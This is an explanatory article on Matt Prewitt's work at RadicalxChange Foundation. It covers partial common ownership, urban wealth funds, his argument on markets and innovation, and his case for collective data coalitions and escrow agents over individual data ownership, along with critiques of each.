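# Matt Prewitt's Essays and Positions as President of RadicalxChange Foundation

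## Who Matt Prewitt is and what RadicalxChange works on

Matt Prewitt is a lawyer and writer who for several years led RadicalxChange Foundation, a US nonprofit that designs new rules for voting, property, money and data and tests them with governments, artists and technologists. His main argument is that individuals can't own data the way they own a car or a house, because a record about one person nearly always contains facts about other people. He wants groups to bargain over its use instead. Since 2023 he has extended the argument to the material companies use to train AI models.

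Prewitt came to the subject from competition law. He took an economics degree at Brown University in 2008 and a law degree at Michigan in 2013, according to Sutter Health's *Matthew Prewitt*, and clerked at a federal court in New York. According to RadicalxChange's *Matt Prewitt*, he also litigated antitrust and consumer class actions on the plaintiffs' side and advised blockchain businesses. His biography at a policy programme, Aspen Digital's *Matt Prewitt*, clumsily but accurately gives his subject as "democracy as a remediation of power concentration". Antitrust lawyers usually respond to a dominant company by suing it or breaking it up, but Prewitt more often wants to let the scattered people who deal with it organise.

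Prewitt ran the foundation until 2025 and kept the title of president at least into that autumn. "Former president" is probably right today, but the foundation's list of publications contains no announcement that he left. The foundation's 2024 tax return, as Siviq reproduces it, lists him as executive director. RadicalxChange's newsletter of 30 September, *Welcoming Jess Scully* (2025), introduced a new executive director and still named Prewitt as president. Two weeks later RadicalxChange (2025) thanked him as "our former Executive Director", and the magazine Noema called him "president" that November. In 2026, RadicalxChange's website listed a staff of three, without Prewitt. *Toward Associational Data Rights*, an August policy brief by Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues (2026), calls him "co-founder", although the foundation's website credits the economist Glen Weyl alone with founding it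 in 2018.

### What came from *Radical Markets* and from Jaron Lanier

RadicalxChange grew out of *Radical Markets* (2018), in which Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner proposed new designs for property, voting and the data economy. Its best-known idea is quadratic voting. As RadicalxChange explains it, everyone gets the same budget of credits, and the number of credits needed is the square of the number of votes cast on an issue, so one vote takes one credit and four votes take sixteen. This lets people show how strongly they feel, but a fervent minority uses up its credits quickly by doing so.

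The book also had a chapter on data as a form of labour. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, had long made a similar case. He and Weyl presented their shared version in *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, a September 2018 article that RadicalxChange keeps on its press list. Data dignity is the view that people should have a say over the data they help create and get a return from it. Lanier and Weyl already wanted intermediary organisations to negotiate on people's behalf, so the idea of collective bargaining over data did not begin with Prewitt.

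Partial common ownership is a property rule under which the holder of an asset names a price for it, pays a recurring fee on that price, and must sell to a qualified buyer who offers that price. RadicalxChange's *Partial Common Ownership* gives COST and SALSA as other names for it. Suppose a painting is worth $10,000 to a gallery and the fee is 5% a year. If the gallery names $10,000, it pays $500 a year. Naming $6,000 would save $200 a year, but a collector could then buy the painting for $4,000 less than it is worth to the gallery. Naming $15,000 would deter most collectors but add $250 a year to the fee. These pressures push the stated price towards what the painting is worth to the gallery, but don't guarantee that the two match. The gallery does best by stating the true value only if the fee rate equals the chance that a buyer will offer that price during the year. If the chance is 20%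 and the fee is 5%, the gallery gains by overstating the value.

Prewitt and Henderson (2024) write in *PCO* that the rule matters to them because most critics of capitalism want to spread ownership among more people but leave ownership itself unchanged. The foundation has tried changing ownership itself in the case of art. It built a prototype and ran a pilot called Fairclouds with the Serpentine galleries' technology programme, as RadicalxChange's *Partial Common Ownership for Serpentine Arts Technologies* describes.

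### Land that a city's residents make valuable

In August 2022, Prewitt and Joel Rogers, a professor of law and sociology at the University of Wisconsin, applied the rule to cities in *How To Harness Cities’ Hidden Public Wealth*. They first point out that many American cities do not know what their property is worth. Boston's 2014 books valued its real estate at $1.4 billion and showed the city $800 million in the red, but a closer appraisal valued the same property at $55 billion. Pittsburgh revalued its property in two weeks for $20,000 and found that it was worth nearly 70 times what its books showed.

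They then ask where land value comes from. Half an acre downtown costs more than half an acre of open country because of the people and public works around it, yet the owner collects the difference. In 1879, Henry George therefore proposed taxing the value of land, apart from whatever stands on it. A tax does not reduce the supply of land, so owners cannot easily pass it on to tenants, and the price of land falls instead.

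Prewitt and Rogers want to replace George's tax assessor with an auction, following a design by Weyl and the economist Anthony Lee Zhang. The city would issue licences to use land and auction each one regularly, perhaps every six or twelve months. The winning bid would go to the outgoing holder. Holders would also pay the public a regular fee, set at a known percentage of the latest price. Because bidders would determine the value, nobody would have to lobby an official about it.

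To get there without a fight over private property, a city would put its own underused land, except parks, into an urban wealth fund. The fund would spend the fees it collects on more land, on public goods that residents choose, or on equal cash dividends. Prewitt and Rogers suggest that if the fund ever owned all the land in the city, the dividend might cover most of a typical resident's housing costs.

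The fund counteracts George's tax, which makes land cheaper, by buying land and pushing prices up. Prewitt and Rogers acknowledge this, since they count on rising prices to win over homeowners. They promise "no financial losers", but somebody still has to pay. If a plot yields $5,000 a year in rent and sells for $100,000, a fund that borrows at 5% to buy it owes $5,000 a year in interest. That leaves nothing for a dividend unless rents grow faster than the seller expected. Renters who hope to buy also face higher prices. The plan looks good for land that a city already owns but much weaker for land it has to buy, and the large dividend depends on buying land.

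Short licences are also poorly suited to building anything. A holder can keep a plot by outbidding everyone, since the bid is returned immediately, but then owes the fee on a higher price. Prewitt and Rogers would let the city lower the fee to encourage long-term investment, though this would reduce revenue. RadicalxChange's *Plural Ownership* now recommends the mechanism for assets where turnover is desirable, which doesn't obviously include family homes.

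### Markets against technology

In *The Progress Paradox* (November 2025), Prewitt challenged a belief cherished in his old profession, that competition produces innovation. The subtitle, which Bunk's *Matt Prewitt* reprints, is blunter than the essay in claiming that when either markets or technology develops, "the other tends to stagnate".

Prewitt begins with an argument Lina Khan made in March 2024, when she was head of the US Federal Trade Commission. She argued that antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T opened the way to personal computers and the internet, while government protection of Boeing brought stagnation. Prewitt agrees with her that protected "national champions" are bad, but disagrees about where new technology comes from.

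His theory rests on the work of two mid-century economists. John Kenneth Galbraith held that fierce competition leaves firms too little profit to pay for research. Kenneth Arrow added that in an efficient market rivals copy the results at once, so nobody has much reason to pay for them. So research happens only if someone restricts competition. The state can do this by funding science directly or granting patents, and a monopolist does it by cornering a market. Prewitt thinks Silicon Valley relies on the monopolist's method, and that investors value startups far above their profits because they expect them to become monopolies or sell themselves to one.

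Prewitt's main historical example is the telephone. Bell's early patents expired in 1894, new operators entered the market and prices fell. But Prewitt writes that the technology stopped improving, because anyone who built better long-distance lines would have had to share them with rivals. From 1907, AT&T bought up small operators with J.P. Morgan's money, and in 1913 it settled with the government on terms that in effect approved its monopoly. It opened a coast-to-coast line in 1914 and Bell Labs in 1925. Prewitt also gives a counterexample, Boeing, which became the only American maker of large airliners in 1997 under few conditions and used its position to extract profits. A monopolist therefore funds research only when it has an obligation or incentive to do so.

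Prewitt thinks even open-source software fits the pattern. If everyone can copy a program, either nobody pays for the next one or the money comes from a company whose monopoly elsewhere profits from the free code. By the same reasoning, he argues that investors soon recovered from their panic over DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that gave away a powerful AI model, because the large American companies still controlled computing power, energy, capital and consumers' attention.

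Prewitt's argument echoes Arrow's 1962 paper, but the same paper showed that if inventors can keep the gains from an invention, a monopolist has less reason to invent than a firm in a competitive industry, because the monopolist is partly replacing profits it already earns. AT&T's later history also fits Khan's view better. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made the company license its existing patents free of royalties and kept it out of the computer business. Bell Labs had invented the transistor under a monopoly, but antitrust law helped other firms build an industry on it. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, are somewhere in between, and Slow Boring's *The Nobel Prize-winning case for a little bit of monopoly* presents their work as a reason to doubt that more competition is always better. In later research on British industries, they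 and their co-authors found the most innovation at middling levels of competition. That supports Prewitt against the textbook ideal of perfect competition, but not the idea that markets decline whenever technology advances.

His policy conclusions need only the weaker claim. If new technology always depends on some restriction of competition, voters can ask who controls the restriction and on what terms. Prewitt thinks they can leave technology to private investors, accept slower progress, or let the state steer. He leans towards state steering, with public ownership of some infrastructure, shorter patents, and a copyright rule that would stop AI companies from claiming "fair use" when they train on protected work. He would also let small businesses negotiate jointly with suppliers, which antitrust law now forbids, even though a single large company may negotiate the same terms alone. He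 also proposes data rights that only large, regulated associations could exercise, and writes, "This has not been tried, and it might work."

Prewitt's faith in the state is new in RadicalxChange circles. In *The Political Philosophy Of RadicalxChange*, Weyl (2019) warned against giving existing governments wide discretion over the economy, such as by nationalising social media platforms. Prewitt recognises the danger and asks for strict ethics rules and a coherent moral vision among officials, but he does not say how a country gets either.

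### From voting and property towards data and AI

The oldest papers in RadicalxChange's archive, from 2017 and 2018, deal with quadratic voting, radio spectrum licences, matching funds for philanthropy and employers' market power. The word "data" first appears in 2019, in nine titles, most of them about data dignity. By that December, Weyl was listing data dignity among the movement's main designs. The Data Freedom Act, a draft law for bodies that would bargain over data, followed in 2020. Prewitt's first Noema essay, published in February 2021, was on the same idea. The foundation was still writing about voting in 2021, when it covered Colorado legislators who used quadratic voting to set priorities.

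In 2022 RadicalxChange wrote that the premises of its first designs were "often too individualistic". It renamed several of them, so that quadratic voting became plural voting and partial common ownership became plural ownership. It also suggested that the right to buy an asset under the ownership rule could be limited to members of a community. This criticism of individualism is close to Prewitt's complaint about individual data rights, but he was hardly its only source. In RadicalxChange's *Why I am a pluralist*, Weyl credits three board members, Danielle Allen, Audrey Tang and Christopher Kulendran Thomas, with teaching him most of what he had learned since the book.

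A report on data coalitions appeared in 2023. In 2024, no titles mentioned data, and pieces such as *The Models Are Yours* focused on AI instead. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025), an academic paper, addresses both subjects. A third of the 2026 titles mention AI by name, and the foundation's website now offers "participatory governance for the age of AI".

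RadicalxChange's projects have changed less than its publications, and it has mostly added data and AI to its older work rather than replacing it. It described six mechanisms in 2026, and only one concerns data. That scheme lets news outlets, including more than 500 in Indonesia, bargain collectively with AI companies. The other five cover voting, deliberation, funding, ownership and local currencies. That summer, 172 Sydney residents took part in its deliberations on housing density. Granted AI's *Radicalxchange Foundation Ltd* lists programme costs from tax filings, including $210,000 for citizen engagement in Colorado and $125,000 for shared ownership of art.

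It is difficult to judge how much of this was Prewitt's doing. Aspen Digital credits him with leading the foundation's research on shared control of information and with helping to pioneer data coalitions, but speakers often supply such biographies themselves, and the archive lists titles without authors. *Radical Markets* covered data before the foundation had a programme. The foundation turned to AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as did much of the policy world. Prewitt's signed work is better evidence of his contribution. From the 2021 essay to the 2026 brief, he returns to the example of a person who hands over a DNA sample and, with it, facts about parents, siblings and children who never agreed to it.

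## Why Prewitt rejects both individual data ownership and open data

Prewitt gave the general argument behind the DNA example in *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, which Noema published in February 2021. He wrote the essay as if from 2022, looking back on a law that forced technology companies to bargain with groups of people over data.

Prewitt begins with a gap in the law. Privacy rules cover information such as medical histories, and copyright and patents cover works and inventions, but none of these cover the data people generate by moving around and using services. Companies collect this data almost freely. His example is a drugstore sensor that records an unidentified person walking past on a Saturday afternoon. That record is hardly a secret or a creation, but many such records together help companies predict what people will do.

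### The printing press

Prewitt compares this trail with books after Gutenberg. The press let writers reach far more readers, but few writers owned one. A writer could rent a press for a small run, but if the book sold well, a larger publisher would flood the market with copies and keep the profit. Power moved to whoever owned the fastest copying machines. After the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648, states imposed harsh censorship, which the more liberal ones dropped in the next century. In 1710 the British Parliament passed the first copyright act, and Prewitt thinks copyright protected authors fairly well until media companies extended it to more than a century.

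Prewitt leaves out that London booksellers lobbied for the 1710 act and that authors usually sold them the copyright outright. This history supports his argument better than his own version does, because it shows that an individual right is worth little to someone who has to sell it to a stronger party.

Prewitt thinks copyright is the wrong model for data. One person can write a book, so the law can give its author the right to it, but data comes from and describes many people, and becomes valuable when somebody combines it. He concludes that data "cannot be owned, but must be governed", and compares individual ownership to thousands of people owning different threads in the same blanket.

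*Solving the Social Dilemma* (Erichsen and Prewitt, 2020) uses an email inbox to show the difficulty with individual data ownership. If Ana has total control over her inbox, she can give every message in it to a stranger, so the people who wrote to her don't have total control over the messages they sent.

Prewitt therefore wants people to think of data in terms of responsibilities rather than rights. Disclosing data can hurt others, but so can withholding it, as when someone refuses to take part in contact tracing during an epidemic. He says decisions about data should be more like voting than like spending money.

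Legal scholars were making a similar case. In *Democratic Data*, a draft from November 2020, Salomé Viljoen, who later co-wrote the 2026 policy brief with Prewitt, argued that plans to give people control over their data and plans to pay them for it both overlook that companies collect data to learn how people relate to one another across a whole population. LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* gives the example of a woman who agrees, perhaps for a wage, to let Google collect data that places her among Millennials, cat lovers and people who let their phone batteries die. Companies then use those profiles on everyone else in the same groups, whom her consent does not cover.

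Viljoen's theory supports Prewitt's diagnosis but also poses a problem for his remedy. Prewitt's favourite examples involve relatives and friends, who could plausibly join the same group. The other cat lovers are strangers, and a group that answers to its members has no particular reason to protect people outside it.

### Ana, Ben and the race to the bottom

Prewitt gives Gmail as an example of a race to the bottom. Once most of the people you wrote to used it, you gained little by keeping your own messages away from Google.

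To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Ana and Ben would each lose $10 if a firm learned their habits, and either one's data reveals 80% of the other's. The firm would pay up to $15 for both sets of data but has no use for one alone. Together they would lose $20, so the sale shouldn't happen. But the firm goes to Ana first and pays her just over $10. Ben has now lost $8 without his consent. Refusing to sell would save him only the remaining $2, so he accepts just over $2. The firm has spent a little over $12 on data worth $15 to it, Ana is about even, and Ben is about $8 worse off.

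Ana may not even get her $10. If the firm approaches both of them at once and each expects the other to sell, each has only $2 left to protect, and the firm gets everything for just over $4.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Too Much Data*. In their model, a platform estimates something about each user, and the leak of information about a user is the fall in the platform's average squared error. The platform pays each seller an amount equal to the extra leak from their own data multiplied by the value they put on privacy. The more other people have already sold, the smaller the extra leak and the lower the price. If two similar users' data has a correlation above about 0.85, the platform pays less in total for both sets than for one. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) find the same downward pressure on prices in *The Economics of Social Data*, where an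 intermediary buys consumers' data and resells it.

So a low price for data doesn't show that people care little about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast their view with earlier arguments that markets would balance privacy against the benefits of data, citing among other works *Radical Markets*, the book RadicalxChange grew out of.

Their results are narrower than Prewitt's rhetoric, though. When everyone values privacy equally, harmful sales happen only if that value falls in a middle range. If Ana and Ben each stood to lose $5, the sale would be worth making. If each stood to lose $13, a firm that bought from them in turn would have to pay $15.60 and would not buy. The harm can be worse when people value privacy differently, because those who don't mind selling their data expose those who mind a great deal. Even a fairly weak correlation between the two groups can then make the market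 do more harm than good, and competition between platforms doesn't reliably help.

The model also supports an argument for collective bargaining that Acemoglu and colleagues don't make. At some prices it has two stable outcomes, one in which both users sell and one in which neither does, and the researchers assume the platform can get the one it prefers. Ana and Ben could block the $4 deal by agreeing to refuse it, but the agreement would have to be binding because the firm could still offer Ana alone $10.

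Acemoglu and colleagues instead suggest a trusted mediator, who would alter the data before passing it on so that it contained nothing about people who had refused to sell. If that worked, individuals could decide for themselves, and Prewitt would have much less reason to want a vote. But the mediator would have to hold everybody's data, including that of the people who refused. The method would also work badly where people's data overlaps heavily. For example, removing everything a DNA sample reveals about the seller's sister would also remove much of what it reveals about the seller.

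### One DNA test, four verdicts

Even a fair price for Ana and Ben would not reflect the sale's effects on everyone else. Henderson and Prewitt (2023) illustrate this in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* with someone who gives DNA to the testing company 23andMe in return for an ancestry report. The deal looks good because the customer is pleased, but it looks bad once you count relatives who wanted to keep their ancestry private. It looks good again if a national research programme uses the data to diagnose diseases, and bad again if insurers use it to discriminate against people around the world with similar genes.

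Henderson and Prewitt conclude that the market price of data is almost useless as a measure of its value to society. They accept that a market gets pencils to people who need them tolerably well. But the location of a desert oasis may go to a buyer who wants to fence it off and charge for water, when it would do more good if a lost hiker had it. In an intolerant society, the secret police might pay the most for evidence of someone's sexuality.

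The highest bidder may indeed be the worst person to have the data, but that doesn't mean a group has to control it, because the law can also restrict what buyers do with it. For example, a map to an oasis is worth little to a would-be monopolist if nobody is allowed to fence the oasis off. Since 2008, US law has forbidden health insurers to use genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums, although the ban doesn't apply to life insurance.

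Prewitt has answered this point twice. With Erichsen he wrote that regulators would need "superhuman knowledge" to decide which uses of data to allow. In the 2026 brief, Cochrane and colleagues add that a single national rule can't suit communities with different values, since one may happily accept targeted ads in return for a free service while another objects to that exchange. The second answer is better, because a group of users has to foresee the same uses as a regulator, probably with fewer staff, but can at least choose differently from other groups.

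The DNA example also counts against letting groups decide. If the right decision can change each time more people are considered, a family or a patients' association can vote sensibly for its own members and still harm people outside the group. Henderson and Prewitt admit this and want a higher authority to settle disputes between groups, which brings back some of the regulator's problem.

### Why not make data free for everyone?

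Prewitt compares individual ownership to Scylla and open data to Charybdis, the monster and the whirlpool that sailors in Greek myth had to steer between. Citing the printing press, he argues that free information has always favoured the owners of the fastest machines, so the richest technology companies will get the most out of any public dataset. He and Henderson add that people who share something openly lose control over where it goes next. For example, a scammer can now imitate someone's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech.

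They don't want to lock data away either. They say the largest research collections of breast scans hold 3 to 5 million images, while hospitals and laboratories have billions that they can't pool without endangering patients' privacy.

The usual argument for open data is that data is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, Prewitt (2025) accepts this for only part of what people call data. He reserves the word "data" for material that is hard to interpret, such as a complex dataset or the works of Aristotle, which scholars still learn from after more than two thousand years, and he considers it a public good. He uses "information" for material with an obvious meaning, such as a password or a large company's unpublished earnings. He calls information rivalrous because the first person to act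 on the earnings makes the money. Most material is somewhere in between, and AI moves it towards the "information" end by making insights easier to extract.

An economist would object that the earnings figure is still non-rival and only the trading profit is scarce. Prewitt's distinction still holds if it is about advantage, but then it depends on how people use the material. Only one trader can be first to act on the figure, but two hospitals can use the same scans to find tumours without either losing anything. AI could also weaken his point about fast machines, because if interpretation becomes easy for everyone, the company with the most computers loses some of its lead.

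The race to sequence the human genome offers a direct test of Prewitt's claim that openness favours the best-equipped firm. In the late 1990s the company Celera competed with the public Human Genome Project, using a huge bank of sequencing machines, and planned to sell access to its results. The public project put its sequences online within a day or so. Celera used them too, but it couldn't keep charging for data that scientists could get free, and it eventually stopped selling the data. The economist Heidi Williams later found that Celera's restrictions had reduced follow-on research and product development by 20 to 30% on the genes it held. In this case, openness did not make Celera a monopolist. However, the public project was not publishing millions of customers' identifiable genomes, so the episode does not address Prewitt's worry about privacy.

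### Let consumers sell to everyone

Economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also start from non-rivalry, but they think consumers should own their data. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2019) compares several sets of rules. Firms that own data use too much of it themselves, because they ignore their customers' privacy, and sell too little to others, because a well-informed rival might replace them. Banning data sales protects privacy, but each firm can then learn only from its own customers. Consumers who own their data weigh their privacy against the money and sell to many firms. *Consumers should own their data* gives the example of Tesla drivers selling their driving records to Waymo as well as to Tesla, so that every company's cars improve. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, consumer ownership often comes close to the best possible result.

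Ana and Ben's problem can't arise in this model, because a person's loss of privacy depends only on how much of their own data firms use, and nobody's sale reveals anything about anyone else. Jones and Tonetti also say they leave out firms that use data to charge some customers more or to refuse them insurance. Their result is therefore persuasive for driving records, which reveal fairly little about other people, but much less persuasive for DNA.

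But Prewitt has no good answer to their warning about hoarding. He and Henderson suggest that a group that cares strongly about privacy might license its data to only one user at a time. If the data were cancer scans, every other laboratory would have to wait. The 2021 essay promises that any entrepreneur with a good idea will have the same chance of access as Amazon or Google, but a group that wants revenue may earn more by selling exclusive access to one rich company.

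### What individual rights still do

Many privacy advocates don't ask for data ownership. Project Liberty's *The Blueprint for the People's Internet* (2024) argues that people should control their identity and data online, and calls this "digital self-determination". New America's *The Data Portability Act* would let users take their data to another service, partly to encourage competition.

Rights like these are compatible with Erichsen and Prewitt's inbox argument. The argument shows that two people can't both have total control over the same emails, but each can still have a right to see them or to stop a company from selling them. European privacy law already allows for this overlap by requiring that a person's right to a copy of their data not harm the rights of others.

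Cochrane and colleagues reply more practically that people lack the time and expertise to use such rights, and that companies design their default settings with this in mind. They also cite Facebook, which let users vote on its data policies from 2009 and scrapped the votes in 2012 because few took part. They blame the low turnout on Facebook letting users vote only on options it had written. That may be part of the reason, but the episode is at least as worrying for Prewitt, who says that choosing a group to represent you takes "a fair bit of engagement, like voting".

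*A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, by Richards, Hartzog and Francis, would require less of users by placing a legal duty of loyalty on the companies that hold people's data. Protection then wouldn't depend on anyone reading terms or voting.

Individual rights also protect people from their own group. Prewitt wrote in 2025 that a body bargaining over data must sometimes override its members' preferences, as a union does, and that those preferences "cannot be sacrosanct". That is a frightening prospect for a gay man in an intolerant town, whose neighbours may outvote him on who sees the town's data. Prewitt's main safeguard is that members who disagree can leave and join another group. But if data is as relational as Prewitt says, data from the man's friends and relatives who stay will still reveal things about him after he leaves.

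## How data coalitions would work

A data coalition is a member-governed body that bargains with companies over the use of its members' data and has legal duties to those members. RadicalxChange sketched the idea in 2019 and turned it into the Data Freedom Act the next year. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Prewitt, Weyl and others wrote the act's first draft. The act would let cooperatives, unions and trusts become coalitions, and would set up ways to audit coalitions, settle disputes between them and share profits among them.

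RadicalxChange's *The Data Freedom Act*, a later summary, presents the law mainly as a way to pay people for their data as a form of labour. In the 2021 essay, Prewitt treats payment as only one of the aims a coalition might have, along with privacy, medical research or social media that does less harm to democracy.

Prewitt thought coalitions could not start without legislation. The law would have to require companies to negotiate with a coalition before using data about its members, because they would otherwise bypass it and buy from the cheapest seller. Regulation would keep coalitions independent of those companies and provide a way to settle disputes over shared data. The law would also have to let people temporarily transfer to a coalition the individual rights they have under European and Californian privacy laws.

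### Handing over your rights

Prewitt explains this last condition in *A Conversation about the Delegability of Data Rights* (Gilman, Prewitt and colleagues), a March 2021 discussion published by RadicalxChange. He describes friends who wanted to move a group chat from WhatsApp to Signal. Nearly everyone was in favour, but they all stayed because a few holdouts mattered too much to leave behind. Prewitt says the group needed a democratic decision. But a vote would have moved the chat only if it bound the holdouts, so members of a coalition have to give up the power to make their own deals.

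Prewitt wants people to delegate their data rights to a coalition for a limited time. If they can't delegate their rights at all, companies can take advantage of them one at a time, and if the delegation is permanent, the coalition can exploit them. Nils Gilman, an editor at Noema, compared the arrangement to baseball, where players are tied to a team for a period and can then leave. Prewitt would also forbid coalitions from selling data outright.

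Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, pointed out that once a company has learned what it wanted from the data, it doesn't matter if everyone then leaves. A ban on outright sale doesn't fully solve this problem, because the company keeps what it learned. Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, asked whether data cooperatives need delegated rights at all. Another participant described Germans who suspected a credit rating agency of discrimination, requested their own records and pooled them to prove it. They didn't need to delegate their rights because they were seeking evidence. A coalition that wants better terms has to be able to withhold data, which is much harder if members can sell it separately.

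### Votes, exits and strikes

In the 2021 design, members vote directly or through delegates, and those who dislike the result can join another coalition. If a coalition can't agree on terms with Slack, the workplace messaging service, its members can't use Slack. Prewitt calls this a "strike" and expects the threat of a strike to make companies treat users better and give smaller competitors a chance.

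During a strike against Slack, members whose employers run on it would lose contact with colleagues. A union can support striking workers from a fund, but a coalition can't replace that contact. Its members would probably move to a coalition that had already signed with the company, and the strike would collapse. The right to leave therefore protects members from a bad coalition but also makes it harder for any coalition to sustain a strike. Longer delegation periods would strengthen strikes, but members would be less free to leave.

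Overlapping coalitions are a harder problem. Freedman (2023), in *Data Unions*, imagines two neighbours with similar lives. One belongs to a union that shares location data freely, and the other to a union that guards it closely. Companies can still work out much about the second neighbour from the first one's movements. Freedman proposes organising unions by place, with local ones nested inside state and national ones, so that neighbours live under the same rules. But then people would have to move house to leave a local union, and sisters in different states would share a rule about their DNA only if the national union set one.

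Because Prewitt prefers choice, he has to find another way of dealing with the neighbours. Unidentified people are also a problem for his proposal. He wants coalitions to negotiate over even a drugstore's record of an unknown passer-by, but the store would have to identify the person to find out which coalition represents them, which would be worse for privacy than the original record. The coalitions could instead agree on a rule for all passers-by, but that rule would also bind people who never joined.

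### Why there are so few coalitions

Henderson and Prewitt admit that by 2023 data coalitions had "struggled to gain momentum". They blame the lack of supporting law, without which a coalition can't stop a race to the bottom or settle disputes with other groups. They also expect powerful companies to resist such a law.

Data coalitions have small precedents. Stanford HAI mentions Driver's Seat, a cooperative of ride-hailing drivers who shared a dataset, and groups in Taiwan that own readings from air and water sensors. Cochrane and colleagues mention data cooperatives in Switzerland. These groups show that people can pool data, but none has made a company like Google or Meta negotiate over its terms of service.

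Older precedents count partly against Prewitt's explanation. Cochrane and colleagues cite the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which let American farmers sell jointly, but farmers had already been forming cooperatives for decades. Unions also long predated the 1935 law that made employers bargain with them. In both cases the law strengthened organisations that already had members. But withholding data often puts less pressure on a buyer than withholding grain, because the company can use a neighbour's data that is nearly as good. Prewitt is therefore probably right that a small coalition has less leverage than a small farm cooperative, though nobody can tell whether a law would be enough until a legislature passes one.

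The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, is a partial test. It recognises data intermediaries, including cooperatives, and restricts their use of the data they handle. Henderson and Prewitt complain that the Act treats intermediaries as marketplaces rather than fiduciaries, which have a legal duty to put their clients first. This is somewhat unfair, since the Act's preamble says intermediaries serving individuals should have such a duty. DTI (2021), a British initiative on data trusts, offered a stricter model in its response to the draft, based on trust law, under which trustees owe undivided loyalty to the people they serve and courts can step in if they fail.

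The draft also said that people could not delegate their privacy rights to a cooperative. Prewitt co-signed RadicalxChange's *A Letter on Data Governance and Democracy*, which cautiously welcomed the Act and similar laws but criticised bans on delegation. An adviser to the European Commission had told Delacroix that even the drafters thought their wording too broad. The final version says only that people can't waive these rights.

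The larger difference from Prewitt's plan is that no company has to bargain with a European intermediary. Few organisations registered, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed making registration voluntary. Prewitt would expect low registration under a law without a duty to bargain, but low demand for the service could also explain it.

### What a coalition could do without a law

In their 2023 report, Henderson and Prewitt ask how coalitions could grow large enough for governments to notice them. They argue that states have no good way to represent the many overlapping groups people belong to. Coalitions would sit between the individual and the state as "bundled publics". Each would represent a particular combination of social settings and interests, and a person could join several.

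The name resembles "plural publics", a term from a paper published earlier that year by Shrey Jain, Divya Siddarth and Glen Weyl. A plural public is a group whose members share an understanding of some information and can keep it from spreading outside the group. Jain, Siddarth and Weyl focus mainly on how such groups communicate. Henderson and Prewitt add a body that represents people and decides who else may use their data. Both papers build on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's argument that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting it came from.

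Any member can still copy the group's data and pass it on. Henderson and Prewitt can't prevent this, so they try to make leaks unconvincing with a designated verifier proof, a cryptographic method from the 1990s. Suppose a coalition wants to prove a fact, X, to a member named Alice. It sends her a proof of the statement "Either X is true, or I am Alice", which doesn't reveal which half is true. Alice knows she didn't make the proof, so X must be true. If she forwards it to Bob, it won't convince him that X is true, because Alice could have made it herself. To convince Bob, the coalition has to issue a new proof with his name in it, which it would do only if its members approved.

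Henderson and Prewitt acknowledge that the method works only for facts that outsiders can't check. Bob may also trust Alice without proof. A company that collects millions of browsing records needs proof even less, since it can compare the records with one another. The method might protect a business secret or a diagnosis, but it would do little about the mass data collection that Prewitt started from.

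Other privacy technologies let outsiders learn from data without seeing it. For example, a user called Charlie could send his AI model to the coalition's computer, where it would run approved calculations on encrypted data and return with an answer. But the answers can also reveal private information. If Charlie learns that ten members earn $50,000 on average, and that the average falls to $48,000 after one of them leaves, he can work out that this person earned $68,000. Differential privacy adds random noise to the answers to make such deductions less reliable.

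Henderson and Prewitt's main criticism is that none of these tools can determine whether a question should be answered. The coalition has to set its rules before it knows what a particular answer might lead to, and Charlie has to decide whether to pay before he knows if the answer is useful. Kenneth Arrow described Charlie's half of the problem in his 1962 paper. A buyer can't judge the value of information until he sees it, and by then he has it without paying.

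### Charlie's restaurant and the escrow agent

Henderson and Prewitt propose an escrow agent, a neutral third party that sees both a question and the data that answers it, and decides whether the answer may be released. The agent could be a person or a program.

In one example, Charlie is in Chicago and wants to know where to go on Saturday night. His model contains the fact that he loves sugary soda, which he wants to keep secret. The best match in the data is a place called Sweet Tooth, but the data belongs to a coalition that allows only uses that support healthy eating. If Charlie sees the answer before the coalition approves it, the coalition has lost control of it. If the coalition sees the question and answer together, it may guess Charlie's secret. So only the agent can look at both.

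Henderson and Prewitt say the outcome might depend on what the agent has to tell the coalition. If it must disclose Charlie's name, his question and the answer, it might protect him by refusing. If it must disclose only his name and the answer, it might agree, because one visit to Sweet Tooth proves little. After enough such answers, though, the coalition could work out what he likes. Oddly, Henderson and Prewitt then drop the coalition's rule about healthy eating, which seems to forbid the recommendation regardless of what Charlie wants to hide. A refusal can also reveal information, because if Charlie knows that the coalition blocks only unhealthy suggestions, he can guess what kind of place ranked first.

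An agent like this would hold many secrets. Henderson and Prewitt would require it to keep a tamper-proof log that regulators or other agents could audit, and they want the public at least to know when an agent has used its authority. These measures would help someone who already suspects a bad decision. But if an agent releases data that an insurer then uses against Charlie's cousin, she may never learn that anyone asked for it. Henderson and Prewitt also warn that agents could compete for business by being lax, so the agents would also need an overarching framework, which the 2023 report tried to do without.

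Some of Henderson and Prewitt's other stopgaps depend on the companies' goodwill. Agents would inspect AI models to see which coalitions' data went into them, and Henderson and Prewitt hope the models' operators will invite these inspections. They also suggest that a monopoly platform could regulate the coalitions on its own service, although Prewitt had wanted coalitions to be independent of the platforms.

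### The 2026 brief

In August 2026, Cochrane and colleagues again turned to legislation in a brief published by the Institute for Family Studies, where Cochrane is a senior fellow. Co-author Lacey Strahm works at OpenMined, whose privacy software Henderson and Prewitt had recommended. The brief's new name for coalitions is "Data Rights Associations." RadicalxChange has also called similar bodies "trusted data intermediaries," and its *Sectoral Data Bargaining* proposes that everyone have the right to opt out of them.

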